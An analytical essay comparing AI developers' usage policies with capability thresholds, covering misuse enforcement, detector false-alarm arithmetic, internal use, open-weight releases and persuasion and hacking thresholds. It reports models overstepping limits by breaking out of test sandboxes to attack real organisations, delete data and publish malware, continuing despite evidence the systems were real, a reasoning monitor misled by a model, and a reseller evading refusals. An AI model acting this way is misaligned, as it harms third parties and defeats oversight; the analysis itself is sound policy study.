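Anthropic says that its rules do not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry". They restrict uses instead of users, so a missile manufacturer may use Claude for its payroll, but neither it nor a hospital may use Claude to design a missile. Anthropic therefore has to separate a customer's permitted activities from its forbidden ones, which can be closely connected.

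Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes six weapons cases in which the company had to make such judgements. In four of them, it concluded that people had used Claude to develop weapons software. A group in northern Yemen wrote guidance code for rockets and test-fired one, apparently without success. A user in China built about 16 modules that simulated jamming and ranked an opponent's radars and missile sites by value and vulnerability. Midway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic's weapons rule covers software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", so it can apply to work like this that could pass for analysis.

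In the other two cases, nobody used Claude to design a weapon. One user, who claimed to edit an internal defence publication in China, collected public information on a microwave weapon for stopping drone swarms, traced its suppliers and drafted briefings for senior officials. A defence journalist might ask many of the same questions. Anthropic's rule covers developing, producing, modifying, designing and testing weapons, but not gathering information about them. However, Anthropic concluded that the user wanted to reverse-engineer the weapon and develop countermeasures, which brings the work much closer to design.

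Anthropic banned the account, but it could have done so on location alone because it does not offer Claude in China. It is therefore unclear whether the same work in a supported country would break the weapons rule. Anthropic could forbid only outputs that go into a weapon, such as code or a specification. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, but the briefings would be allowed. A rule based on purpose would cover them, but Anthropic would have to know what users intend, and several of the people in these cases had taken steps to hide their intent.

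OpenAI's ban on political campaigning depends on what people do with a text after the model writes it. Under OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a candidate's staff may have ChatGPT draft a speech or brainstorm slogans for a person to deliver. They may not have it write campaign emails or tailor messages to groups of voters, even if someone reviews each message first. So 200 words in favour of a ballot measure are allowed as talking points but not as a mass email. OpenAI might notice a request for 50 versions or a connection to mailing software, but not a campaign that asks for one speech and pastes it into an email.

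### From contract to closed account

Until October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve the applications they built on its models. The next month, the company also stopped requiring them to register applications and began to rely on automated and manual monitoring. Monitoring burdens honest developers less, but the company may learn of a violation only after it has begun.

Enforcement now starts with the contract, which gives the company grounds to act. Automated systems then look for violations. Detection is simplest for known images of child sexual abuse, because software can compare a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with the fingerprints of known images on a list. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse (Anthropic, 2026). Of these, 12,614 came from such matches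 and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for images not yet on any list.

Most other violations depend on context. One of Anthropic's six weapons cases involved a buyer in Russia evading European trade controls on goods with military uses. The buyer asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches. Each request looked mundane by itself, and the scheme was visible only when someone put them together. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar division of labour for outside developers using its Gemini models, in which automated systems scan the traffic and people investigate projects that keep showing suspicious activity.

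Anthropic's penalties range from warnings to throttled service, suspension and account closure. According to *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google's help page on enforcement, Google notifies users when it confirms a violation, and after repeated violations it may restrict their AI products or even their whole Google account. All three companies accept appeals.

### Cloud providers and customers' products

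A hospital may buy access to Claude from a cloud provider and build it into an app for patients. Anthropic's policy binds both the hospital and the patients, but Anthropic may know much less about the patients than about people who use its own app. Anthropic says only that its tools for detecting child abuse images cover its first-party services. Some services also offer zero data retention, under which they keep no copy of requests and answers, so investigators have little to review. If a patient breaks the rules, Anthropic may be able to close only the hospital's account.

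The account holder may also be a victim. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole companies' API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Some of that traffic may have looked to an automated system like a paying customer's.

Unauthorised resellers make enforcement harder still. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on altering the chikungunya virus's transmissibility and ability to evade immunity. The research was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer service. The platform routed their traffic through the United States and used a zero-data-retention service to hide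 the content.

Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator was back within days. Its customers continued to reach Claude through partners that retained no data. The developer also changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

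Anthropic prohibits unauthorised resale. OpenAI has returned to advance approval for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models, a new requirement listed in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). An application that only uses a model to power its own features doesn't need approval. The rule lets OpenAI ask, before any harm occurs, how an intermediary will police its users, but the chikungunya platform would have been very unlikely to apply.

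### Bans and threat reports in 2026

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, more than sixteen times the 690,000 it reported for the same months a year earlier (Anthropic, 2025). The company received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. The number of mistaken bans may be higher, since some people with a good case presumably never appealed.

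The total is a poor measure of dangerous misuse because it includes violations of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, and because it counts accounts rather than people. One account in the threat report was a relay that served more than a dozen customers. A group in Russia that designed a swarm of attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

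The threat report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes cases in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biology. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and warns that they are not typical. In one, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. The report also shows that much of the suspicious traffic is ordinary. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 biology research efforts, most of them civilian science.

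Three of OpenAI's reports in 2026 concerned covert influence campaigns. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably in China, that wrote posts about data centres, electricity prices and tariffs. Neither group appeared to attract much genuine engagement. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in the lowest category on a scale of how far such activity spreads, because it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of reaching a wider audience. ChatGPT had refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. It gave general advice on storing data, but none on collecting it, when asked to design a system for monitoring public opinion online. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

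The campaigns in the October report reached further. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives appeared to control through a fabricated identity. The operatives used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread so widely that officials denied them. But local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, seem to have written much of the centre's published research themselves, so filtering ChatGPT's answers could not have stopped that part of the campaign.

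The Iranian operators pitched articles under seven fake journalist identities. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The articles dated from July 2025 to October 2026, about fifteen months of publishing before OpenAI announced the bans. The operators' social media comments attracted little attention. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that, across the campaigns, false stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than fake accounts did. It added that the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, which is hard to tell from ordinary office work.

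None of these figures measures the share of misuse that the companies catch. Leaving mistaken bans aside, the number of bans depends on both how many accounts break the rules and what share of them the company detects. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans could mean that it caught 95% of 12 million such accounts, or 10% of 114 million. The sixteenfold rise could come from more misuse, better detection, more users or a wave of automated sign-ups. The reports also exclude people whom the policy deterred from trying to break the rules.

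The cases that companies do find may also be unrepresentative. Many of the people in the 2026 reports were connecting from countries where the companies offer no service, and had disguised their location. They may be the most frequent offenders, or just the easiest to notice, since a disguised connection is a warning sign. A company also sees only part of what each offender does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observed that threat actors combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models. In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Georgetown University researcher Josh Goldstein warned against reading too much into an early OpenAI threat report. The article called the campaigns OpenAI had found simplistic and ineffective, but cautioned that later ones might not be.

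A company could estimate its detection rate by having testers break its rules, without warning its monitors, and counting how many violations the monitors catch. Outsiders would need permission to do the same, because OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and Anthropic forbids attempts to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation.

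## Harms that one kind of rule catches and the other misses

A company's models could still do harm even if it detected every breach of its usage policy, because some harms involve no breach. Capability thresholds also miss some harms. Often one kind of rule catches a harm that the other misses, but sometimes both miss it.

### Harm that takes little ability

Fake nude images and unfair loan refusals can be produced by systems that come nowhere near a capability threshold. Making a fake nude of a colleague takes only a photograph and an image generator. Automating loan decisions takes even less, since lenders were scoring applicants with simple statistics decades before chatbots existed. Both harms fail at least two of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a danger, because they are not severe enough and people could already cause them with the tools of 2021.

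The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on advice from over 100 experts, lists sexual images made without consent among the well-documented criminal uses of AI, along with scams, fraud and blackmail. Systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited, according to the report. The 2025 edition also covered bias, but the 2026 edition does not, because it considers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves fairness to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, so a harm can be left out of this kind of assessment without anyone judging it unimportant.

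A usage policy deals fairly well with fake nude pictures of real people made without their consent. The company can forbid them in one sentence, and the request and the result usually make a breach obvious, because hardly anyone has a good reason to make such a picture. But the rule is only useful if the company wants to enforce it. The maker of an app built to produce these pictures will not ban them, so preventing them falls to laws such as the EU's ban on nudification apps.

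The loan case is harder because Anthropic's two conditions for high-risk uses, qualified review and disclosure, are not well suited to finding bias. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants have similar finances, and the model recommends approving 600 people in the first group and 500 in the second. A reviewer reads one file at a time, and each refusal may look defensible. The reviewer would see the difference of 100 approvals only by comparing the groups, which neither condition requires. Anthropic could not easily make that comparison because the bank holds the records.

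Defenders of capability thresholds reply that the thresholds were never meant to cover such harms. Anthropic, for example, deliberately leaves them to its Usage Policy and other work. There is also a practical argument for leaving them out. Almost every image generator would cross a threshold low enough to cover deepfakes, so the threshold would not help anyone decide which models need special treatment.

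That seems right, but it leaves these harms entirely to the usage policy, and small harms can add up. A hundred million frauds that cost their victims $2,000 each would total $200 billion, a scale that OpenAI calls severe. They might still fail its condition about the tools of 2021 if the fraudsters used old methods and only worked faster. A framework with this condition can therefore leave out a very large harm if it is made up of many small, familiar ones.

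### Requests whose purpose is hidden

In the virus example, the student, the vaccine researcher and the attacker can all type the same sentence. Only the attacker is breaking the usage policy, so the company has to work out who is asking. Attackers are so rare that even an excellent detector could flag more legitimate users than attackers.

Suppose a model has 1,000,000 users, 10 of whom are attackers. A detector flags 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

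| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attackers** | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| **Everyone else** | 9,999.9 | 989,990.1 | 999,990 |
| **Total** | 10,009.8 | 989,990.2 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged user is an attacker is the number of attackers flagged divided by the number of all users flagged:

9.9 ÷ 10,009.8 ≈ 0.001

If the company closed every flagged account, it would ban about 1,000 legitimate users for each attacker. Catching the last 1% of attackers would barely change this ratio, so the company would have to reduce false alarms. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 legitimate users.

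Investigators could check the flags by hand in about 2,500 hours, at 15 minutes per flag, which a large company could afford. But they would learn little if they only reread the same sentence. A second detector, just as accurate and fully independent of the first, would leave 9.8 attackers and 100 other people flagged, so about one flag in 11 would be correct. Real detectors are unlikely to be independent. A vaccine researcher who sets off the first by asking how a virus evades immunity will probably set off the second for the same reason. A useful second check needs a different kind of evidence, such as the account's history or the user's employer.

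False alarms also accumulate for people who do a lot of legitimate work in a sensitive field. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of a researcher's requests at random, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 requests is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Once a model is dangerous enough to cross a capability threshold, the company can block the answer for anyone who sets off the detector, without having to determine who is an attacker. In the invented example, this would turn away about 10,000 legitimate users to stop 10 attackers. If each person asks once, blocking is worthwhile when answering an attacker does more than about 1,010 times as much harm as answering a legitimate user does good. Help with a pandemic virus could easily exceed that ratio, but help with an insulting message would not, so there is good reason to filter broadly only for the first.

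Defenders of usage policies can answer that a flag doesn't have to lead to a ban. The company can warn the user or watch the account, and close it only when more evidence comes in. False alarms then do much less harm, but a patient attacker also gets more time. Companies increasingly offer verified access to the researchers whom the filter blocks most often.

Anthropic ran a real search on a similar scale in 2026, though it was looking for misconduct by its models rather than its users. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, for signs that a model had reached the internet. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed these and found the four serious incidents that the company already knew about, one for every 2.3 million flags, and no others as serious.

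This search had an advantage over a search for attackers, because a transcript can show whether a model broke into a real system but may not show a user's purpose. Even so, an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts.

### Harm with no misuser

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic checked its own records and, nine days later, reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, it found a fourth incident, from January.

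All four happened during a standard exercise in which a model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they attacked real organisations.

Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had a similar name, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company but stopped when it identified the system as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties after it was unable to abort its task. When Anthropic reported the first three incidents,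 it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Other developers' models have left their test environments too. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, reports that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot reached the internet through a configuration flaw but did no direct harm. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model was looking for the answers to a test.

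It is hard to say what a usage policy could have forbidden here, or whom it could have bound. Anthropic's testers were running a legitimate exercise. Irregular, which supplied the test environments, did not know about the open connection, and a mistake of this kind is not misuse. The victims had no contract with Anthropic to break. The model did the damage, but it can't sign a contract or lose an account.

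If a customer had run the same exercise, the policy would cover the case a little better. Anthropic holds people who deploy agents responsible for what the agents do, and its exception for security research requires authorisation, which the real targets had not given. The customer would probably have broken the rules without meaning to. The policy would make clear who was to blame, but the threat of a penalty does little to deter someone who doesn't know anything is wrong.

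A rule about how to run the exercise would have been more useful. Anthropic could have required anyone running it to check first that the machines were offline, or required the instructions to list the permitted targets. None of the four prompts listed them. The company now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. These requirements are a kind of use restriction, though they apply to a supplier rather than a customer and guard against carelessness rather than malice.

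Capability thresholds are more relevant to these incidents, but they did not catch them either. The exercise was meant to measure what the models could do, so Anthropic ran it without the classifiers and monitoring it adds at release. It relied on the test environment being isolated, which it was not. Anthropic's framework also has no separate threshold for hacking. Its threshold for misaligned systems covers sabotage that could substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe, and these incidents were far smaller.

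Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead with the attack significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

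These results bear on whether a use restriction can work when the developer gives it to the model. A clear statement of the permitted targets might have stopped Opus 4.7, but it is less clear that it would have stopped Mythos 5, which took severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of the exercise. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, they always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

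The best argument for the existing rules is that the safeguards behind them would have worked. Anthropic found that the hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The company built such classifiers to stop people from misusing its models, but they can block a dangerous action whether or not a person wanted it. A safeguard that is switched on can therefore prevent a harm that the usage policy doesn't describe.

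Other monitors did less well. One that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had concluded that nothing was real and the monitor accepted that conclusion.

Both companies have since added controls that do not depend on a test result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors whether models try to escape a test or unexpectedly get online. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI has tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

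### Use inside the developer

A developer's own staff are the first to use a new model, and they have not accepted a customer contract. The developer can discipline staff who misuse the model, but only if it finds out, and discipline is little help if the misuse is catastrophic or the developer's leaders are responsible.

Capability thresholds may not apply in time either, since OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and problems can appear well before release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of an OpenAI model trained to work on tasks for a long time. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. The model was at fault in this case, but a malicious employee would have had the same opportunity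 to cause harm before release.

For the automated-research threshold, Anthropic's framework recommends an internal usage policy to keep staff from getting significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks the policy should bind contractors as well as employees and hold even for insiders "with maximal levels of access", such as the most privileged engineers and the chief executive. The developer would also have to guard against insiders modifying the model without permission.

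It makes sense to introduce such a policy at this threshold. Someone who wants to do enormous harm from inside a company normally needs help from colleagues, any of whom may refuse or report the plan. A model that can replace a whole research team removes much of this protection, because one person could give it all the work.

It also makes sense to include the chief executive. Suppose the chief executive orders an engineer to remove the safeguards from a copy of the model. If the internal policy is only a document, the engineer has to choose between following the policy and following the order. If the company has divided access so that no one person can both change a model and run it, the chief executive has to persuade several people. A log that nobody can delete would also let others see the attempt. Anthropic recommends compartmentalisation but does not prescribe a particular arrangement.

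The recommendation, like the rest of the industry-wide list, does not bind Anthropic. Anthropic itself plans to collect logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. That might well catch an engineer who misbehaves, but whether it would restrain the chief executive depends on who reads the alerts and what they can do about them.

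Anthropic's other arrangements leave some doubt about this. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, which the board must approve, and have the final say on most Risk Reports. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously. A report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct must go to at least one board member, but the framework has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive.

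Outsiders may also learn about a risky internal model late. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. People inside the company may be using the model in the meantime.

A developer might object that strict internal rules would slow safety research, since researchers sometimes need models that do not refuse. This objection is weaker against Anthropic's version, which covers only significant help with a catastrophe, so a team could still study dangerous behaviour under supervision. The objection that the company would be policing itself is harder to answer. A company has an interest in enforcing its usage policy against customers, but if its chief executive broke an internal rule, enforcement would fall to subordinates and the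 board.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model has to decide what to do about dangerous abilities before it releases the weights. If it later finds that the model is more dangerous than it thought, it cannot add a classifier to the copies people have already downloaded.

Moonshot faced this decision in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 that used much more computation in the later stages of training (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). The company had not set out to teach the model to hack, but its hacking ability rose because security material was mixed into the general training data and the practice tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot removed this material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

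It then tested the effect on tasks that required exploiting flaws in real software. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of them within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

- Gain in hacking score without the cuts: 90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2 points
- Loss from the cuts: 90.5 − 81 = 9.5 points
- Share of the gain that the cuts removed: 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17%

So Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but that may hardly hinder an attacker who can keep trying or choose among many targets. Anyone it did hinder could download another open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which Constantin reports scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. A skilled user might also train the missing material back in.

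Moonshot defends the release by arguing that it does not extend the frontier of hacking ability, which the company does not want open weights to do. It says that closed models released at least three months earlier are still better at hacking. It also argues that abilities should spread gradually and that open access helps defenders too, for instance when they check old code that seldom gets a security review.

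Outside tests broadly support the claim about timing. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that the two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached this level before. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. In July, the institute had estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 narrow tests, for instance, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed most like a Claude model released 4.3 months earlier, Clark reported in *Import AI 465* (2026).

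Moonshot's principle works like a capability threshold that rises a few months after a closed developer releases a stronger model, regardless of how much harm a model at the new level could do. The principle also compares models' abilities but not their safeguards, so two models with equal scores can carry very different risks. Anthropic can put classifiers around Mythos 5 and close an attacker's account, but nobody can do either for a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro running on an attacker's own machines.

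A delay of a few months still helps if defenders use it to fix their software. A more pessimistic article in Lawfare agreed with the Five Eyes, an alliance of five countries' intelligence services, that nobody can now limit AI's hacking abilities to benign users.

After release, the developer can only try to restrict use through the licence. Meta's Llama licences include an acceptable use policy, and Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks it. To do so, Meta has to learn about the use, identify the user and show that the software contains Llama, possibly in a modified form. If the user ignores the termination, Meta has to go to court. The licence is unlikely to deter a criminal who is already breaking hacking laws.

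Licence terms work better on people with something to lose. A bank that uses Llama to decide on loans is easy to identify and has lawyers who read contracts. It can expect to pay if a customer or regulator discovers a breach. Licence terms are therefore most useful against harms that require little capability, while developers remove dangerous training data to guard against attackers who would ignore the licence.

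Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has a different purpose. It permits people to use, modify and distribute the model, and its main conditions, as TechInformed describes them, concern money and branding. Willison (2026) quotes one under which a business offering the model as a service must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million over 12 months.

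That condition could still help restrict harmful uses. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people will use it through a hosting company. Willison counted seven that offered it through a single marketplace in July. These companies can see requests and close accounts, much as Anthropic can, and Moonshot could use its agreements with the larger ones to make them enforce a usage policy. However, an attacker could choose a smaller host with looser rules, or rent hardware and run the model themselves.

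## Persuasion and hacking: one danger under different rules

Developers disagree about which dangers need a capability threshold. OpenAI has thresholds for hacking but none for persuasion, Google DeepMind has one for each, and Anthropic has none for either and relies mainly on its Usage Policy. A missing threshold affects what a company has promised to do before release, though the company may still address the danger in other ways.

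### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. By April 2025 the company's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion that month. The medium rating had probably had little effect, since OpenAI removed the low and medium levels in the same revision, saying they played no part in how it ran the framework. Losing the High level for persuasion mattered more, because a later model might have reached it.

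In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that it would handle persuasion with three other tools. The Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, rules out manipulating people's political views. The usage rules restrict campaigning and lobbying, and investigators look for misuse such as influence operations. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as an industry standard for recording where content came from and state laws on the same subject.

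Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thinks defending only against dangers that a company can lay out in detail is doomed to fail, and he pointed out that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a Research Category, the label it uses for dangers that don't meet its five conditions for tracking but still deserve study.

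OpenAI could reply to the first point that a threshold nobody can measure gives no guidance on when to act. The second point is harder to answer. OpenAI put nuclear weapons and self-copying models on the research list because they did not meet the conditions, so failing to meet them can't be why it left persuasion off. Including persuasion would have committed the company to little more than further study.

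The framework still covers one form of persuasion. One of its Research Categories is the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving access, for instance by posing as a colleague who has forgotten a password. OpenAI therefore still studies whether a model can trick a bank's employees into giving it network access, but under this framework it doesn't study whether the model can persuade a million people not to vote.

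Persuasion returned in May 2026 in the OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does, and includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A manipulation campaign that caused a $2 billion bank run could therefore count as severe under this document but fall far short of the hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework.

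The return has had a limited effect so far. OpenAI sets three tiers of ability each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Without tiers, OpenAI has not defined in advance which test results would be a reason to hold a model back.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

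In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a critical level for models with powerful manipulative capabilities. The current wording covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, with additional expected harm on a severe scale. That harm is measured against a world without generative AI, so an advertiser's ordinary success in changing people's minds does not count.

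A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new tests of models' ability to manipulate people, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) described one such experiment. Researchers recorded participants' views on a subject, then randomly assigned them to a group without AI, a group with a model that was explicitly steered, or a group with a model that was not. Afterwards they measured attitudes again, looked for changes in behaviour and debriefed everyone. The company wants to know how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries to.

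The experiment shows that researchers can measure at least part of the ability, which weakens the argument that persuasion should be left out because it can't be measured. But it can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold. A participant might change their mind during the study, then change it back a week later or never act on it. Whether changed attitudes lead to severe harm also depends on how many people the manipulator reaches. Google DeepMind concedes that research on the subject is at an early stage, and it labels the threshold exploratory.

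The two companies agree on much of this. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for a manipulative model because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI also relies on society for much of the response, and slow, reversible harm would not meet its requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. But Google DeepMind used these considerations to decide how strict the response should be, while OpenAI uses its requirements to decide whether to set a threshold at all. Google DeepMind's approach seems better for a danger that researchers don't yet understand, because even a weak threshold gives the company a reason to keep testing.

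### Hacking at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's High level for hacking covers a model that removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, which it might do by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. A model reaches the Critical level if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

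OpenAI also tracks hacking because a model that could break out of its test environment or disable monitoring would undermine the company's ability to track every other danger. A High hacking rating therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, as well as safeguards against misuse before release. A customer contract could not address this danger, since it comes from the model and starts inside the company. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still expressed moderate worry about where OpenAI had set its thresholds, especially for hacking.

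Anthropic restricts hacking through its Usage Policy rather than a capability threshold. The policy prohibits finding or exploiting flaws in a system without its owner's permission, writing malware, and building tools to compromise many systems at once. Real-time classifiers help enforce these rules, and vetted security professionals can apply to have fewer requests blocked.

Anthropic's framework covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, which may explain the omission. Most hacking is far less severe, but an attack on many power grids at once might qualify. The framework could also cover hacking indirectly, because a misaligned model might use hacking to commit sabotage and because the threshold table includes automated weapons research. Neither route would cover a criminal who used a well-behaved model to shut down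 hospitals.

A fuller explanation would belong in Anthropic's Risk Reports, where the company has promised to give its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess.

### What depends on the choice

Both companies may screen requests for malware with the same kind of classifier, but they have made different promises about hacking before a release.

| | OpenAI: hacking threshold | Anthropic: usage rule on hacking |
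|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | High: no release without adequate safeguards. Critical: development halts until the company has specified them | The Usage Policy sets no condition for releasing a model |
| **Published tests** | Results for every tracked danger at each major release, with some redactions | Risk Reports must cover the dangers in the threshold table, which omits hacking |
| **Sign-off** | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides | The Usage Policy requires nobody's approval for a release |

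Anthropic can still choose to delay a model or publish hacking tests, and its Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant release decisions. But it has made fewer commitments on hacking than on biological weapons, for which it promises in the framework to maintain or improve the existing classifiers. The table contains no such promise for hacking, and the Usage Policy mentions only safeguards that "may block or limit certain outputs".

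OpenAI's Astra model is the best evidence that a threshold can slow a company down. On 6 August, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and the next day it published a warning, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, as its framework required. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful hacking.

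That was 27 days after the warning and two days after OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. The delay to the release itself may have been longer or shorter, because the company had not announced a date. Another OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face had also put the company under pressure, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI stressed its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The threshold probably made some difference, because Astra had no part in that breach and OpenAI cited the framework when it slowed the work.

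The episode also shows how much discretion a threshold leaves. The framework uses the word "halt", but OpenAI continued some Astra training under stricter security. Version 2 does not specify which safeguards would meet a Critical standard, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the safeguards at release were good enough.

For persuasion, the positions are partly reversed. OpenAI's promise to publish test results covers only tracked dangers, which no longer include persuasion. A far more persuasive model could be ready for release without triggering any step in the Preparedness Framework. At Google DeepMind, a model that reached the manipulation threshold would need a safety case and internal approval before external release. But Google DeepMind promises less about publication. It aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to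 public safety, and may include test results.

Formally, a threshold is harder to change than a usage rule. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the framework after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board's members, and the company must publish a record of what changed. In the Usage Policy, Anthropic says only that it will update the policy as technology and risks evolve. But Anthropic put five versions of the framework into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, while it revises the Usage Policy about once a year.

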